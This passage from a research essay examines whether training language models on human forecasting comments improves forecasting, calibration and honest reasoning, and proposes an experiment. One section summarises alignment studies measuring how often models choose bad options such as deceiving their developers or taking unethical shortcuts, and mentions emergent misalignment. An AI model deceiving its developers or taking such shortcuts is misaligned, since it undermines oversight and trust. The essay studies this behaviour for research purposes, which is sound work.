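One explanation is that models already know the advice but have trouble applying it. For example, no North Korean leader had visited Seoul in 65 years, which suggests a very low base rate for a visit by Kim Jong Un. But Kim had agreed in September 2018 to make the trip, and publicly agreed visits happen far more often than that. A model told to use base rates still has to choose which past cases to count. Commenters sometimes argue about this choice, so training on their comments could in principle teach a model something a prompt can't, though no experiment has tested this.

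### Calibrated statements

There is good evidence that training on outcomes improves calibration, and some that the improvement carries over to other subjects. Afifi and colleagues cut the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 0.185 to 0.128. Chandak and colleagues' model became better calibrated on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and on two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning, although it was trained on news events. With better calibration, a developer could reduce made-up answers by having the model say "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below 10%.

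Training on comments by well-calibrated people is different, and it could even do harm. Suppose specialists comment on many questions, giving 90% to half of them and 10% to the rest, and are perfectly calibrated. A model that lacks their knowledge can't tell which questions got which number, so the best it can do at predicting the next word is to assign equal probability to "90%" and "10%". If it then writes one of those numbers, it copies the specialists' confidence without the knowledge that justified it. The event happens half the time whichever number it writes, so its average Brier score is 0.41, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

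The problem shrinks if the comment gives the evidence before the number, or if a developer averages many sampled answers. In this example, the average would be near 50%. Reinforcement learning mostly avoids the problem because the reward depends on the model's own numbers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) notes that adjusting a model's probabilities afterward, with a correction learned from its past errors, can work better than forecasting-specific fine-tuning. This adjustment also takes much less compute.

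A better-calibrated model can still give probabilities that contradict each other. The probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't should add up to 100%. On two measures, Chandak and colleagues' training made violations of this rule 46% and 37% worse, though it reduced overall violations across their ten consistency checks by 15% and 4%. (The paper's main text gives larger overall improvements, 44% and 19%, than its detailed results.) Training on reversed questions, as suggested earlier for comments, might also reduce violations of this rule.

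### Honest reasoning outside forecasting

The evidence on character comes from studies unrelated to forecasting. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how the training text portrayed AI. For one model, about 1% of the text was generated documents in which AIs face a tempting bad option, such as deceiving their developers, and choose the good one. The researchers then had the models choose between two actions in similar situations.

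| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The advantage remained after the models were later trained as chat assistants. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Most of the benefit appeared even when the researchers added the documents only near the end of initial training, using about 500 million tokens. Seven passes over the estimated 70 million tokens of forecasting comments would provide about as many training tokens, so the small size of the collection alone doesn't rule out a similar effect.

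In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied what the text needs to contain. They fine-tuned a Claude model on thousands of examples in which an AI turned down an unethical shortcut, but this lowered its rate of bad behavior in tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI advised users on ethical dilemmas worked equally well, although the tests put the AI itself in the dilemma.

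This favors training on forecasting comments that give reasons, rather than on bare numbers, and suggests that a few million tokens of excellent text might be enough. Quality mattered a lot in the Claude experiments. The rate of bad behavior was about 1% when Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's principles, and 19% when the researchers skipped that step.

But forecasting comments differ from those texts in an important way, because they show people on a website, while the documents described AIs and the conversations showed an AI giving advice. Kutasov and colleagues found that an older Claude model behaved considerably worse in a test scenario when the AI in it had a different name, so a model's good behavior can be limited to one character. A model might learn that forecasters on Metaculus admit uncertainty and still answer a medical question with false confidence, because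 it is answering as a different character.

Neither study measured honesty about uncertainty. Kutasov and colleagues tried generating examples with an instruction to acknowledge uncertainty openly, but their most successful instruction combined this with transparency and respect for rules, so we can't tell what the uncertainty part contributed. Tice and colleagues report that their documents did not protect models from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.

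Of the three hopes, this one has the least direct evidence. It also has the fewest obvious substitutes for human comments, since training can use outcomes to reward accurate forecasts but not honest explanations.

### When the training text contains the test

Training on comments makes a model's forecasting harder to test. Researchers usually measure forecasting by asking a model about events whose outcomes are known but that the model has not read about. If the training text includes a thread where someone announces the result, the model can score well from memory.

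A dated cutoff is the standard protection against leakage. Halawi and colleagues chose 1 June 2023, trained on questions that had resolved before that day, tested on questions that opened on or after it, and discarded questions that spanned it. Discarding the spanning questions is especially important when the training text includes comments. Suppose a trainer uses comments up to June 2025 and tests on a question that opened in March and resolved in September. The comments can't contain the outcome, but they may include a hundred human forecasts and the arguments for them, so a model could repeat the majority view and appear to have worked out the answer.

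*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) makes the same point about comparisons between models and markets, which become circular if the model can access the market's forecasts. The paper suggests showing the model the crowd forecast openly and measuring whether it improves on it. That is fair, but it can hide differences between models. When Afifi and colleagues revealed the market price, every model moved close to it and none reliably beat it. To test comments as training text, it would make sense to run the questions both with and without the crowd forecast.

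A cutoff also can't separate seen from unseen events if its date is unknown. Alibaba has published no official cutoff for the Qwen3 models that Chandak and colleagues used, and the models output inconsistent dates, most often October 2023 or June 2024. The researchers therefore counted only events after the models' release in April 2025 as unseen.

Web search can reveal the answer to the model, because news sites update old articles and a search engine may rank pages by what later turned out to be important. Chandak and colleagues searched a fixed archive for articles published up to a month before each question's resolution date. Afifi and colleagues searched the live web but blocked prediction-market sites, filtered results by date, and had another model check the remaining results. Strict filters can also block useful pages. In the Iran example, they rejected both pages that the model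 tried to open, which may be one reason its information was so out of date.

The choice of forecast date can leak information about the answer, because questions with a deadline usually resolve early only if the answer is "yes". If a tester asks for a forecast halfway between a question's opening and its resolution, an unusually early date suggests "yes". Halawi and colleagues avoided this by spacing their dates between the opening and the scheduled close.

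Leaked answers damage training as well as testing. Over 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' software selected contained the answer. A model trained on uncleaned questions got worse at forecasting, probably because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on comments that announce results could have the same effect.

The safest test uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet. It is slow, and each new model needs a new set of questions because its training data will cover the events in the old ones.

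### An experiment that would test the comments

The experiment could start from an open model of about 8 billion parameters with published training data and a known cutoff. Researchers would continue its pretraining on the roughly 70 million tokens of comments, limited to questions that resolved before the cutoff. Each comment would appear with its question and date, and would end with the commenter's probability if there is one. Four passes over the comments would total about 280 million tokens, and researchers would mix in an equal amount of the model's original training text to preserve its other abilities.

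Four other copies of the model would get the same treatment, each with a different text but the same number of tokens, passes and training steps.

| Text in place of the comments | What a difference from the comments would show |
|---|---|
| More ordinary web text | Whether comments do anything beyond extra training |
| News and online discussion of the same events from the same dates, with few probabilities | Whether forecasting matters, or only knowledge of the subjects |
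| The same comments with their probabilities exchanged at random | Whether the model uses the link between an argument and its number |
| The same comments rewritten as answers from an AI assistant | Whether it matters who appears to be speaking |

The exchanged probabilities correspond to the randomized outcomes in the Phi-4 study. Researchers would also have to change numbers inside the comments, such as "I'm at 15%", or the text would reveal the original probabilities. The rewriting should change only the framing, because a modern model asked to improve a comment from 2016 might correct it with hindsight.

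All five copies would then receive the same training as chat assistants and take three tests. For forecasting, they would use the same archived articles to answer questions that opened after the cutoff. For calibration, they would answer factual questions and state their confidence. For honest reasoning, they would give advice on subjects where the evidence is mixed, such as health or home repairs. Graders who didn't know which copy had written an answer would check whether it included the weak points. The researchers could also remove the main piece of evidence from the prompt and see whether the model's confidence falls. If it doesn't, the model's stated reason probably wasn't the real one.

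The forecasting test would need about 1,300 unrelated questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain in Brier score as small as Halawi and colleagues' 0.007. This assumes that the two copies' forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, which gives the difference between their Brier scores on one question a standard deviation of about 0.09. Metaculus's bot tournaments produce around that many questions in a year. Using a base model with a cutoff in early 2025 would avoid the wait, because enough later questions have already resolved.

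The computing required is manageable. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 GPU-hours to train a slightly smaller model on 550 billion tokens, or about 36 GPU-hours per billion tokens. With 4 billion tokens of chat training, as in their study, and three runs of each version to measure the effect of chance, all 15 runs would take about 2,500 GPU-hours. By comparison, Chandak and colleagues used about 20,000 GPU-hours for their whole project.

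If the comments work better than the ordinary text, a follow-up could test whether filtering them helps by training one copy of the model on the half with the best text scores and another on a random sample of the same size. Comparing the best half with the full collection would be misleading, because the full collection contains twice as much new text.
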